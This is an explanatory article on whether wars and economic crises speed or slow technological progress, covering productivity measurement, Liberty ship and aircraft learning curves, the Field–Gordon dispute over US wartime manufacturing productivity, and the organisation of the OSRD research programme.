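# Do wars and economic crises speed or slow technological progress? The evidence from economic history

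## What counts as faster or slower technological progress

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people know how to make and do, and in how much they can produce from a given amount of work and equipment. Wars and economic crises affect it in several ways at once. A government at war may spend heavily on radar and nuclear physics while its army takes students from the universities and enemy aircraft bomb its factories. A banking crisis may cut off credit to a promising young firm and, in the same year, close an old one that wasted labour. Economists and historians have argued for more than a century about whether, on balance, such shocks speed progress up, interrupt it, or mostly change which technologies people work on.

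People disagree partly because they use "progress" to mean invention, adoption or measured productivity. Invention is the discovery of a method that nobody had before. Adoption is the spread of that method among the people who could use it. Measured productivity is output divided by the labour, or the labour and capital, used to produce it.

An invention, its widespread use and its effect on output can be decades apart. English ironmakers learned to smelt iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in about 1709. The economic historian John U. Nef (1944), in *Wars and the Rise of Industrial Civilization, 1640-1740*, found it puzzling that they made little use of the process until 1775. According to Nef, coke smelting, the steam engine and other devices led to a great rise in industrial output from 1785 onward.

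A shock can push invention, adoption and productivity in opposite directions. In a 2015 post on the blog Crooked Timber, the economist John Quiggin gave penicillin as one of several examples. Scientists did the underlying research in the 1920s and 1930s, and the push to produce millions of doses came in the Second World War. If the people who ran that push left other research unfinished, discovery slowed in the years when patients gained most. Emergencies also tend to lower productivity for some years because they shift workers and money to unfamiliar uses, according to the account of Alexander Field's work in Bunk's *Dispelling the WWII Productivity Myth*. A recession can instead raise productivity. Suppose an industry has two plants that work equal hours, one making 10 units an hour and the other 6, so that the average is 8. If a slump closes the weaker plant, the average rises by 25 per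 cent to 10, even if nobody invents or adopts anything that year.

### Total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people get better methods, but it also rises when they merely get more machines of the old type. Economists therefore also use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to a combined measure of labour and capital. Its growth is the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of both:

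TFP growth = output growth − (capital's weight × capital growth) − (labour's weight × growth in hours worked)

The weights add up to one. Economists usually take them from the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers.

In an invented country, capital earns 30 per cent of income and labour 70 per cent. In one year output grows by 3 per cent, the stock of buildings and machines by 4 per cent, and hours worked by 1 per cent. Capital accounts for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points, which leaves 1.1 points for TFP. Labour productivity grows by about 2 per cent, 0.9 points more than TFP, because each worker has more equipment.

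Because TFP is a remainder, it includes errors in the other terms as well as improvements in technology and organisation, and shocks make those errors large. In a slump, firms leave machines idle, but the machines stay in the capital statistics. If output and hours both fall by 5 per cent and capital does not change, the formula gives −5 + 3.5 = −1.5 per cent, although firms have lost no technical knowledge. This is one reason why TFP is procyclical, rising in booms and falling in recessions. In a war, the larger problem is measuring output. Ordinary markets do not set the prices governments pay for bombers and shells, so the growth figure depends partly on how statisticians value them. A single year's movement in TFP during a war or a crisis is therefore weak evidence about technology. It is safer to compare a normal year before the shock with a normal year well after it.

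### Patents and citations

The usual measure of invention is the patent, a temporary legal right to exclude others from an invention, which the inventor gets in return for publishing it. Patent offices record the date, inventor, place and technical field, so a researcher can follow radio patents in a single US county year by year. No productivity statistic is that detailed.

Patent counts miss a good deal, however. Companies keep many processes secret. Most scientific findings and better ways of organising a workshop never become patents, and Alexander Fleming did not patent penicillin after discovering it in 1928. Patents vary enormously in value, and firms' readiness to file them changes with the law and commercial habit. In wartime, governments order some applicants to keep their inventions secret, which can push a patent's recorded date years past the date of the work. A patent also does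 not prove that anyone used the invention.

Researchers use citations to correct some of these problems. Later patents cite earlier ones in the same line of work, and researchers count these citations to separate important inventions from trivial ones. They also use citations to trace spillovers, the benefits of research that reach people or firms who did not pay for it. But citations take years to accumulate, so recent inventions look less important than they are. Patent examiners add many citations, sometimes to patents the inventor had never seen. Nobody can cite an invention that a secrecy order still hides. US patents have regularly listed citations only since 1947, so the citation record for inventions from earlier wars starts late.

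### Comparing with a world without the shock

Whatever the measure, comparing progress before and after a shock does not show what the shock did. That requires a comparison with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the shock, which nobody can observe. For example, in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), Vernon Ruttan asks whether commercial firms would have developed each technology that US military buyers helped along even without that help.

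Shocks may also have economic causes. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) examines what preceded the outbreak of wars since 1870. Civil and colonial wars tended to follow rising inflation and slowing growth, so a bad economy may have helped to cause them, and blaming the war for all the later weakness would overstate its effect. Wars between states showed no such pattern. Leaving out the civil and colonial wars, along with six interstate wars that had short-term economic motives, hardly changed the paper's estimates.

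Many studies build the counterfactual by difference-in-differences. They compare the change over time in places or fields that a shock hit hard with the change in those that it hit less. Suppose a government places large war contracts in radio and few in textiles, and inventors file these (invented) numbers of patents a year:

| Field | Before the war | After the war | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100 | 160 | +60 |
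| Textiles | 80 | 110 | +30 |

The estimated effect of the contracts is 60 − 30 = 30 patents a year. It is right only if radio would have gained the same 30 as textiles without the war. If radio was already growing faster in the 1930s, the estimate is too high, so careful researchers check whether the two fields moved in parallel before the shock.

The problem is more awkward when the shock helps one group at the expense of the other. Suppose both fields would have gained 50 patents in peacetime, and the war drew engineers out of textiles and into radio. Then the war added 10 patents to radio and took 20 from textiles. The country lost 10 patents a year, but the calculation still gives +30. This type of evidence is good at showing where research moved but much weaker at showing whether a country got more research in total.

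### One-time gains and faster growth

A shock may move an economy to a higher or lower path that then rises at the old rate (a level effect), or it may change the yearly growth rate itself (a growth effect). The two can look much alike in the early years. If productivity starts at 100 and normally grows by 2 per cent a year, a one-time gain of 10 per cent lifts it to 110 at once and to 134 after ten years. An extra percentage point of growth each year also brings it to 134 after ten years. After fifty years, productivity is 269 with no shock, 296 with the one-time gain and 438 with the faster growth.

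Ten years of data after a war are therefore not enough to tell which of the two happened. A programme could also have a weaker effect and only bring inventions forward, say by five years. At 2 per cent progress a year, that is a gain of about 10 per cent, which would look like a level effect until the rest of the world's research caught up and the gain disappeared.

### Four kinds of shock

The word "shock" covers events that affect research and production in very different ways. In a mobilisation far from the fighting, the state takes over much of industry and places enormous orders, but the factories, universities and people at home stay out of the enemy's reach. War on home soil adds destruction, occupation and flight. Using data on 60 countries up to 2023, Federle and colleagues found that in a war of average intensity, output in the country where the fighting takes place falls almost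 10 per cent below its pre-war trend, and TFP drops substantially. Countries that fought on foreign territory saw no fall in output, and their TFP rose marginally.

In the Second World War, the United States fought almost entirely abroad, while Poland, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan suffered destruction at home. Britain falls somewhere between, because Germany bombed it but never invaded.

A long military rivalry brings decades of spending on weapons and research without general mobilisation or much destruction in the rival countries. The main case is the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, from about 1947 to 1991.

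A financial crisis does its damage through credit, demand and budgets, without destroying buildings or killing scientists. The Great Depression began in 1929 and reached its low point in the United States in 1933. Full recovery came only around the start of the 1940s, after a second slump in 1937–38. The 2008 crisis grew out of US mortgage losses in 2007, became a worldwide panic when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and led to the deepest recession in the rich countries since the 1930s. Federle and colleagues cite earlier work by Cerra and Saxena, which found that output losses from banking and financial crises last longer than those from civil wars, despite the lack of physical destruction.

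### Three positions

The German economist Werner Sombart made the classic case that war drives progress in *Krieg und Kapitalismus* (War and Capitalism, 1913). Earlier writers had treated wars as a result of capitalism, and he asked how far the reverse was true. He acknowledged that states borrowed private savings that could have gone into trade and workshops, and by his figures England's public debt rose from £400,000 in 1603 to £885 million in 1816. But he argued that war also built the modern states and won the colonies, and that the new standing armies created private fortunes, a capitalist outlook and above all a large market. *Werner Sombart and the Deep Origins of Creative Destruction* (Diebolt, Diebolt and Mishra, 2026) highlights a passage in which Sombart described shipbuilding and metalworking as products of war that stripped Europe of its forests, until the shortage of wood pushed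 producers to coal and coke. He limited his claim of war's overriding influence to the period up to about the end of the eighteenth century.

Tyler Cowen (2014), an economist at George Mason University, made a narrower argument in a *New York Times* column. Cowen argued that the benefit comes from the possibility of war, rather than from fighting, because it makes governments take basic decisions seriously, such as whether to invest in science or free up the economy. Cowen's examples are nuclear power, the computer, modern aircraft and the internet, all of which the American government helped along while facing the Axis powers or the Soviet Union. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, took six years by Cowen's count and used 0.4 per cent of US output at its peak. Cowen did not recommend war, and thought that 2 per cent growth in peace had big advantages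 over 4 per cent with many more deaths. A post on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, *Is the lack of war hurting economic growth?* (2014), added that too high a risk of war also harms growth, because it makes property insecure.

Nef held that war interrupts progress, and he read the history of coke the opposite way from Sombart. Serious attempts to make pig iron with coal began in the peaceful reign of James I, and coke seems to have come from drying malt for beer. Nef granted that war could help technology by creating furnaces, machines and public works that also serve peacetime industry, by producing weapon designs that manufacturers later adapt, and by concentrating more talent on technical problems. But he thought peacetime industries posed more of those problems than armies did, and that military work drew inventors away from them. He argued that if war had been the main spur to technicians,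 they would not have taken until about 1775 to meet the armies' most urgent need, a great addition to the supply of metal. Nef widened the argument in *War and Human Progress* (1950), which, according to SHOT's obituary *John U. Nef*, disputed the established belief that the greatest advances came under wartime pressure. The economic historian Joel Mokyr later endorsed the conclusion, judging that "the balance is negative" after counting the costs, in a 1990 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013).

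Quiggin's version of this position is based on opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by choosing one thing over another. War makes development, the work of turning known science into products, more urgent and draws effort away from research. Development can produce impressive results for a few years by drawing on earlier discoveries, but the scientists who would have made the next ones are doing military work, serving in the army or dead. John Aziz replied to Cowen on other grounds in The Week's *No, war doesn't boost economic growth*, arguing that average growth was highest between 1950 and 2012, when deaths in war had fallen steeply. Aziz acknowledged that military build-ups with little actual fighting had brought some economic benefit.

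Others hold that research spending matters and that war is only one of the occasions for it. Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, argue from 125 years of US data that military budgets raise output for a long time because they shift public spending towards research, and that public research also has such effects without a war. *Does the Right Hold the Economy Hostage to Advance Its Militarist Agenda?* (2014), from the Washington think tank CEPR, accepted Cowen's list of inventions but argued that American liberals had long supported government research of this sort, while conservatives went along only when the purpose was defence. On that reading, a foreign enemy helps get the money through Congress but contributes nothing to the science itself. How much this help matters depends on what governments would have spent on research in peacetime.

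## Learning on wartime production lines and the productivity of American industry

The best-known evidence that war speeds up progress comes from American shipyards and aircraft plants in the Second World War. A Los Angeles shipyard needed 1.7 million hours of work for its first standard cargo ship and fewer than half a million for its last, which it finished in May 1944. Such cases led economists to the idea that producers improve by producing, so large government orders make industry more productive. The economists Robert Gordon and Alexander Field disagree about the war's effect on the country as a whole. Gordon argues that the war permanently raised what American industry could do. Field accepts that the gains in the shipyards and aircraft plants were real, but argues that American manufacturing was less productive in 1948 than in 1941.

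### The learning curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright showed that the cost of an aeroplane fell in a regular way as a factory's total output of that aeroplane grew. The usual formula for this learning curve is:

hours for the nth unit = hours for the first unit × n^(−b)

In this formula, n is the total number of units of the product the factory has made, and b measures how fast hours fall. Each time n doubles, the hours are multiplied by 2^(−b). If hours fall by 20 per cent with each doubling, 2^(−b) equals 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

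If the first ship takes 1,000,000 hours and each doubling of total output cuts the hours per ship by 20 percent, the second takes 800,000 hours, the fourth 640,000, the eighth 512,000 and the hundredth about 227,000. The gains come quickly at first because total output doubles quickly. A yard that finishes one ship a week doubles its total four times in the 15 weeks between its first ship and its sixteenth, but needs 64 weeks for the single doubling from its 64th to its 128th. A factory that switches to a new product starts again near the top of a new learning curve.

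The formula describes a pattern without explaining it. In ordinary times, a factory's total output and technical knowledge outside the factory both grow steadily, so it is very hard to tell which is lowering costs. War production is more informative because output of each weapon rose sharply and then stopped. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used this to separate the two causes in a very large collection of data on American military products. They found that production experience and technical progress that would have happened anyway contributed roughly equally to lower costs. A learning curve that attributes the whole fall in costs to experience would therefore overstate the effect of government orders by a factor of about two.

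### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a plain cargo ship that American yards built to one standard design. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them in four years. Workers welded large sections together in another part of the yard, and cranes then lifted the sections on to the slipway (the berth where a ship takes shape), where crews joined them into a hull. Hours per ship fell steeply at all four of the largest yards:

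| Yard | First ship (thousand hours) | Last ship | Fewest hours for any ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 1,735 | 475 | 406 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164 | 352 | 302 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199 | 465 | 412 |
| Oregon | 1,058 | 530 | 294 |

Calship built 336 Liberty ships, a little over eight doublings of output, and its labour hours per ship fell by about 14 per cent with each doubling. That fits the range of 12 to 24 per cent that the economist Allan Searle calculated for the yards in 1945. Twenty years later Leonard Rapping found that, after allowing for labour, equipment and calendar time, each doubling of a yard's cumulative output went with an 11 to 34 per cent rise in production. Robert Lucas, a leading theorist of economic growth, later called the Liberty ships the best evidence he knew about productivity gains on the job.

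Rapping had no figures for equipment, however, and instead used the number of slipways, which hardly changed at any yard. Thompson (1997), in a draft of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went to the National Archives for the missing records. At Calship, the original slipways and supporting facilities accounted for only a third of the roughly $27 million that the government eventually authorised. The rest paid for additions such as a larger prefabrication plant, automatic welding gear and heavier cranes, many of them made after the yard had begun dozens of ships. Because total investment and total output rose together, a calculation that leaves out investment attributes to experience gains that came from the new equipment.

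Thompson used the dates of large investments in equipment such as cranes to argue that they were responses to sudden increases in the number of ships the government wanted, rather than results of experience. On 16 January 1942, for example, Calship won a contract for 109 more ships, and on the same day the government approved $2.8 million for prefabrication and welding. Experience probably still played some part. The vice-chairman of the Maritime Commission, which ran the programme, told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted".

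The draft also challenged the assumption that all the ships were alike. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous. Thompson blamed poor supervision and defective welding by workers whose pay rewarded speed, and found that high productivity strongly predicted cracks. The yards were also still under construction when they built their first ships. Leaving the first dozen or so ships out of the comparison removes perhaps half of the wartime gain.

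In 1997 Thompson concluded that these factors left almost nothing for learning to explain at Calship. The published paper, Thompson (2001), has the same title but is more cautious. It found that estimates of learning change when the new capital figures are included, and that yards achieved part of the measured gain by lowering quality. The Liberty ships therefore do not show that the same workers with the same tools became several times faster through practice. They are better evidence that a very large order can raise productivity when it comes with money for equipment and an unchanging design.

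### Aircraft plants under pressure

Aircraft were the largest item in the American military budget. Between January 1942 and the peak of production, the number of aircraft built rose about three and a half times, while hours worked and factory floor space each rose about two and a half times. That implies total factor productivity rose by roughly 35 per cent, and by far more if output is counted in tons, because the aircraft got bigger.

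Those figures do not show that orders caused the improvement, because the military sent orders to plants it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki (2023), in a summary of *Learning By Necessity*, reported that the usual learning-curve calculations suffer from this reverse causation. Production lines with more accumulated output had already been more productive over the preceding year.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) looks for changes in orders that were unrelated to how good a plant was. Its data come from monthly reports that every aircraft maker had to send to the Army Air Forces, covering 61 plants, 83 aircraft models and 204 production lines. Ilzetzki's 2023 working paper describes the data in detail. Each plant reported the hours that went into the last aircraft it delivered that month, its floor space in use and the number of people on each shift. Productivity is therefore measured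 in physical aircraft and does not depend on the prices the government paid.

The method uses an instrument, a variable that affects a plant's productivity only through its orders. Ilzetzki sorted aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers. For a fighter line in a given month, the instrument is the number of fighters that all the other lines in the country produced that month. Military strategy determined the national demand for fighters relative to bombers. In August 1943, for instance, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt in Germany, which was beyond the range of escort fighters. The losses convinced commanders that bombers needed escorts. A fighter plant that got more orders for such a reason did not get them because it was efficient. Ilzetzki then compares the later productivity of lines whose type was in greater demand with that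 of other lines in the same months.

*Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki 2025), a survey of the economics of rearmament, reports that in the published version of the study, TFP rises by 0.4 per cent within a year of a 1 per cent increase in demand. A production line that received 10 per cent more orders than its peers was thus about 4 per cent more productive a year later. The working paper had estimated the effect at about a third of a per cent. It also found that little of the gain could be attributed to experience itself. Current orders and accumulated output moved so closely together that their effects were hard to separate, but once current output was controlled for, the effect of past output faded within months.

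Productivity gains were much larger in plants that were short of capacity. Ilzetzki measured this by a plant's utilisation, which would be 100 per cent if its busiest shift ran around the clock. The typical aircraft plant reached 52 per cent at the end of 1942, against about 35 per cent in peacetime. In the working paper, plants that began the war with above-average utilisation gained 60 per cent more in output per hour from the same increase in demand, and twice as much in TFP.

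A plant with an idle night shift can meet a new order by staffing that shift, but a plant that already runs day and night must pay overtime, compete for scarce workers or wait for new buildings, so each extra aircraft costs more than the last. Redesigning the production process costs roughly the same in either plant, so it becomes worthwhile sooner in the one that has used up its easier options. Ilzetzki calls this response "learning by necessity", as opposed to learning through repetition.

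Before the war, workers built aircraft almost by hand, to each buyer's specifications. During the war, plants switched to standard models, interchangeable parts and production lines. They also sent more work to outside feeder plants, whose share of hours rose from 10 to 30 per cent for the typical plant. At Boeing's Seattle plant, a case in the online appendix to Ilzetzki's 2024 study, output per hour on the B-17 bomber grew by 240 per cent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war. The skill of Boeing's workforce fell over that time, because experienced craftsmen enlisted or became supervisors and new recruits seldom stayed long. The improvement came from managers, who cut the stocks of parts on the floor to eight or ten days' supply and divided assembly into smaller sections so that more people could work on one aircraft without getting in each other's way. Most of these methods had been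 standard in car factories for years, so the aircraft plants were adopting methods rather than inventing them.

The plants made these gains even though their contracts gave them little reason to save money. The government usually repaid a manufacturer's costs and added a fixed fee for each aircraft, so the government kept most of any saving. Quality is harder to judge because no inspection records survive. Ilzetzki found that the centres that repaired and adapted finished aircraft did not need more staff when a plant's productivity rose, which suggests that the gains did not come simply from lower quality. Aircraft do not seem to have been unusual. The appendix cites learning coefficients of 0.21 to 0.26 from Thompson's published work on ships, equal to a fall in hours of about 14 to 16 per cent with each doubling, and 0.32 from the study by Lafond and colleagues.

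Ilzetzki's evidence is stronger than the older learning curves, but it does not show whether the war raised American productivity. He compares each line with its own past and with the other lines in the same month, so his estimates exclude anything that helped or hurt the whole industry at once. They also treat each redesigned aircraft as a separate product with its own starting point, and so leave out the hours that plants lost when switching models. Field's argument depends heavily on losses of that sort.

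### Manufacturing from 1941 to 1948

Field compares 1941 with 1948 because he regards both as peacetime years, though many people think of 1941 as a war year. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) points out that barely 5 per cent of the real defence spending of 1940–45 had taken place by the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By then American plants had finished only one in twelve of the 300,000 aircraft they would build. In 1948 demobilisation was largely complete and unemployment was 3.8 per cent.

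The calculation uses the formula for TFP growth from the previous section, with weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour. Between 1941 and 1948 manufacturing output grew by 1.98 per cent a year, hours worked by 1.94 per cent and capital by 6.75 per cent:

1.98 − (0.3 × 6.75) − (0.7 × 1.94) = −1.40

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing rose by 3.05 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941. Over the next seven years it fell by 1.4 per cent a year, which left it about 9 per cent below its 1941 level.

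The most contestable number is the growth of capital. During the war the government paid for and owned many factories, which the standard statistics of private capital omit. Field added them back, which raises the capital stock by 8 per cent in 1941, 50 per cent in 1944 and 32 per cent in 1948. In an earlier paper, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), Field counted only private capital, which grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and found that TFP fell by 0.55 per cent a year. The size of the decline thus depends a good deal on how government plant is counted, including whether factories that had made bombers and shells should count fully as capital in 1948 if they were of little use for anything else. But the decline would disappear only if capital grew by as little as 2.1 per cent a year, and private capital alone grew faster than that.

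Growth in output per hour, which can be calculated without estimating capital, also slowed. In American factories it fell from 3.22 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941 to 0.04 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, even though workers had far more equipment in 1948 than in 1941.

How much of the shortfall the war caused depends on how fast manufacturing TFP would have grown without it. Field assumes that it would have kept growing as it did in the 1930s, but his own figures for other periods suggest that this is optimistic. Growth had already slowed from 5.1 per cent a year in the 1920s, and it was only about 1.5 per cent a year between 1949 and 1973. If growth would have slowed anyway, the war caused less of the shortfall than Field's assumption implies. Even so, the stagnation between 1941 and 1948 was much worse than any of those rates.

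By the 2018 calculation, TFP in private business outside farming rose by 1.29 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. The gains came mainly from shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies, rather than from manufacturing. The government had not prioritised new plant for any of these industries, so they had to manage with the equipment they had.

### The price of a bomber

Field's estimates for the war years are more dramatic but less certain. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimated that manufacturing TFP fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, or by 5.1 per cent a year between 1941 and 1945. By 1944 about 40 per cent of manufacturing output was munitions, which had no civilian buyers and so no market price.

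Field uses two heavy bombers to show why wartime output is hard to measure. The B-29 cost on average about three times as much as the older B-24, but it flew further, carried more, had a pressurised cabin and aimed its guns with an early computer. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, the price of bombing capacity did not rise. If it was worth only two, part of the price difference was inflation, and the country produced less than the spending figures imply.

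In an invented example, a plant cuts the hours for a B-24 from 100 to 50 over its production run, and then switches to the B-29, for which hours fall from 300 to 180:

| How many B-24s one B-29 is worth | Hours per B-24 equivalent, start of B-29 run | End of B-29 run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 150 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 200 | 120 |

Hours per aircraft fell by half on the B-24 and by 40 per cent on the B-29. But under every assumption, the plant used more hours for the same bombing capacity at the end of the B-29 run than at the end of the B-24 run. If a B-29 is worth 1.5 B-24s, the plant ended up less productive than when it built its first B-24. Hours per aircraft fell almost throughout, and the losses came in the changeover, when the plant went from the end of the B-24 learning curve to the start of the B-29's.

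The same can happen to a whole sector. When a car maker with decades of experience making cars switches to tanks, it may learn quickly on every product it makes while its average productivity falls. Its productivity falls again when it switches back to cars. The evidence from the shipyards and aircraft plants can therefore be consistent with Field's figures.

American statisticians had no good way to value the new weapons. Milton Gilbert and George Jaszi of the Commerce Department wrote in 1943 that, for lack of data, they had assumed that munitions prices were flat. Later official price series show them falling, which raises measured output and productivity. Current methods of adjusting prices for quality improvements rely on producers' costs or on what buyers will pay, and Field argues that neither would work for a product whose only customer was the government. He instead adjusts the value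 of munitions using the prices of consumer goods, which he concedes is open to question. The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production does not solve the problem, because by 1944 more than half of it consisted of hours worked, adjusted upward for assumed productivity growth. Productivity estimates based on the index therefore reflect that assumption.

The comparison of 1941 with 1948 mostly avoids this problem, because in both years factories mainly made civilian goods sold at ordinary prices. The wartime figures are only rough evidence that the decline was deeper during the war and partly reversed afterward.

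### Why productivity fell

Field thinks the main cause was the sudden, radical and temporary change in what factories made. Before the war the car industry used 18 per cent of the country's steel, 80 per cent of its rubber and 34 per cent of its lead. The government halted civilian car production, so the industry stopped improving its main product and made things that were new to it instead.

Shortages reduced productivity further. In 1942 the American economy went from a surplus of materials to a shortage, and Japan's conquests cut off most of the country's natural rubber. Factory managers who could not count on deliveries had good reason to order early, order too much and hold on to workers until the parts came. Because contracts repaid most costs, this hoarding cost manufacturers little. But extra stock in one plant left another short, and production lines stopped and started. Field finds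 considerable evidence that efficiency was a low priority during the war.

Some material in Ilzetzki's appendix supports Field on this point. Aircraft firms hired extra workers because they knew some would be absent each day. Workers missed an average of 6 per cent of hours, and as many as half the workers at Ford's Willow Run bomber plant quit in a single month. But Ilzetzki disputes the related idea that war orders shifted work towards inefficient firms. The gap between the most and least productive aircraft makers narrowed during the war, so the allocation of work seems to have improved, at least in that industry. This finding concerns firms that made similar products, so it does not address the cost of moving the whole sector from one set of products to another.

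### Gordon's case and Field's reply

Gordon set out the opposing view in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), which Field's 2018 paper quotes at length. Gordon called the case for a wartime "economic miracle" overwhelming, and argued that the experience of the shipyards could be generalised to all of manufacturing. Every part of manufacturing, he wrote, had helped make military equipment or components, and firms struggling to meet almost infinite orders adopted whatever they had learned about efficient production. The government had also paid for new factories and machine tools that industry could use after the war. Gordon held that the gains would last because "technological progress does not regress" and people "do not forget."

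The argument about factories applies differently to output per hour and to TFP. New plant should raise output per hour, but it had done little to raise it in manufacturing by 1948. It raises TFP only if it produces more than its cost would suggest. Field took his figures for government-owned plant from an article that Gordon published in 1969 about capital that the official statistics had missed.

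In 2025 the journal *Social Science History* published a symposium on Field's book, *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022). The symposium's introduction, *Economics of the Second World War*, proposes testing the finding of a productivity decline on other war economies and predicts that the American case will not prove an anomaly. Most of the contributors accepted the main argument and questioned secondary points. Peter Meyer suggested that inexperienced workers may have lowered productivity. Field doubted it, because the switch to new products had made much of the existing workers' experience irrelevant and because managers valued women for electronics and small-parts assembly. Hugh Rockoff suggested that the war gave Americans confidence that they could solve large problems. Field thought this hard to evaluate, and added that overconfidence may have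 contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and to the Vietnam War.

Field also replied to Gordon, whom he named as a remaining sceptic. He cited supporting data for Canada from Vincent Geloso, another contributor, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1946 conclusion that output per hour in American manufacturing was lower in 1919, after the First World War, than in 1914. More importantly, Field argued that his conclusion does not require a wartime decline in productivity. Even if metalworking and chemical firms became more efficient during the war, most of what they learned concerned particular products, and the country stopped making most of those products by the time Japan surrendered or soon after. Firms would then have had little use for what they had learned, even if they remembered it.

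### Whether the learning lasted

Research on single firms gives mixed support to Gordon's claim that people do not forget. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that production experience at a maker of commercial aircraft faded over time, so costs did not simply fall as total output rose. Ilzetzki's working paper uses a rate of forgetting of 5 per cent a month, taken from Benkard. At that rate, a firm that stopped production would have just over half its experience left after a year and about a sixth after three. Experience also carries over poorly between products. Irwin and Klenow's study of microchip makers, described in Ilzetzki's 2025 survey, found that rival firms learned substantially from one another, but that a firm's experience with one generation of chips hardly helped it with the next.

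Other wartime solutions suited only wartime conditions. Field gives the example of a type of roof support that builders made from kiln-dried timber when they could not get structural steel. It worked well, but builders no longer needed it once steel became available again.

Better ways of running a factory should stay useful for longer than better ways of riveting a particular wing, because a firm can apply them to whatever it makes next. Training Within Industry, a wartime government programme, taught supervisors in war plants how to instruct workers, improve methods and handle disputes. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022), cited in Ilzetzki's 2025 survey, found that government-funded training of workers and managers during the war raised firms' productivity. Aircraft plants gained the same general kind of knowledge when they switched to production lines. Ilzetzki's working paper also found that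 plants that built large numbers of aircraft during the war took out more patents in the following decade, though only if they had been short of capacity. These patents date from after the contracts ended, which suggests that at least some of the wartime learning lasted.

Ilzetzki is therefore more hopeful than Field about military spending. The 2025 survey estimates that a temporary increase in that spending of 1 per cent of GDP could raise long-run productivity by a quarter of a per cent, through learning and research together. This would be a modest rise in the level of productivity, not in its growth rate. The estimate also applies to a build-up that leaves most civilian production running, whereas the United States stopped making cars in 1942.

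Many of the buildings and machines did find later uses. *Guns and Ice Cream*, a post on the economist J. W. Mason's blog, argues that firms quickly turned much of the wartime investment to civilian purposes. The communities that received wartime plants also did well for a long time, according to Garin and Rothbaum (2024), cited in Ilzetzki's survey. Both findings are compatible with Field's, because a converted bomber factory can be useful and still produce less than a factory designed for refrigerators would have done at the same cost. A new plant may also have drawn in workers and firms that would otherwise have settled elsewhere, in which case part of the town's gain came at the expense of other towns.

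## Concentrated research programmes in the Second World War

During the war, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a new US government agency, paid scientists to work on weapons and medicines that no factory could yet make. It spent $536 million by 1946, or more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. This was 10 to 100 times what the federal government had spent on research before the war. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, found 2,254 contracts with 461 firms, universities and other contractors in the agency's archives. At the wartime peak, government-funded research produced about one in eight US patents.

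The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) supported work on radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb, and people who call for a crash programme today usually have one of these in mind. Whether they show that war speeds up progress depends on how much scientists already knew in 1940 and on what happened to invention after the contracts ended.

### How OSRD worked

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed to President Roosevelt that civilian scientists work on military problems. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee that month, with Bush in charge. A year later Roosevelt placed the committee inside the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and could take a device from the laboratory into development. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*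 (Gross and Sampat 2022) describes how the agency handled each stage of the work.

Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's own scientists, the army and navy, or Allied governments. One of the agency's specialist sections turned each idea into a short proposal with a plan, an expected cost and a list of possible contractors. The committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision, immediately in urgent cases. A project had to help win the current war, which is why OSRD put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets. In medicine, the agency told researchers what the services needed, invited proposals and had panels of doctors and scientists grade them.

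Bush's group contracted the research out instead of hiring scientists into government laboratories. In the summer of 1940 they surveyed the staff and equipment of American universities, and they used the resulting list throughout the war. They looked for whoever could do good work soonest with the fewest new people and buildings. Contractors agreed to study a problem and report by a certain date, not to deliver a finished product, and they chose their own methods. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and OSRD extended them if the work went well. It paid contractors their costs and an allowance for overheads. Most began work on the basis of a letter, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. The preference for speed concentrated the money heavily. According to *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received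 23 per cent of it and the California Institute of Technology 17 per cent.

When nobody knew which method would work, OSRD often paid for several at once. If five methods each have an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a single method. The four extra programmes would look wasteful in peacetime but may be justified in a war, when a few months' delay can lead to thousands of deaths. The benefit shrinks if the methods share a weakness, because they then tend to fail together.

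Patents caused the most trouble with firms. OSRD's predecessor committee at first reserved the right to decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They had spent years and their own money building expertise, and the government could have licensed the results to their competitors. The committee gave way and granted contractors the first right to patent, while the government received a free licence for military and national defence purposes. The government kept its stronger claim in medicine, in the large university laboratories it had equipped, and eventually in nuclear fission.

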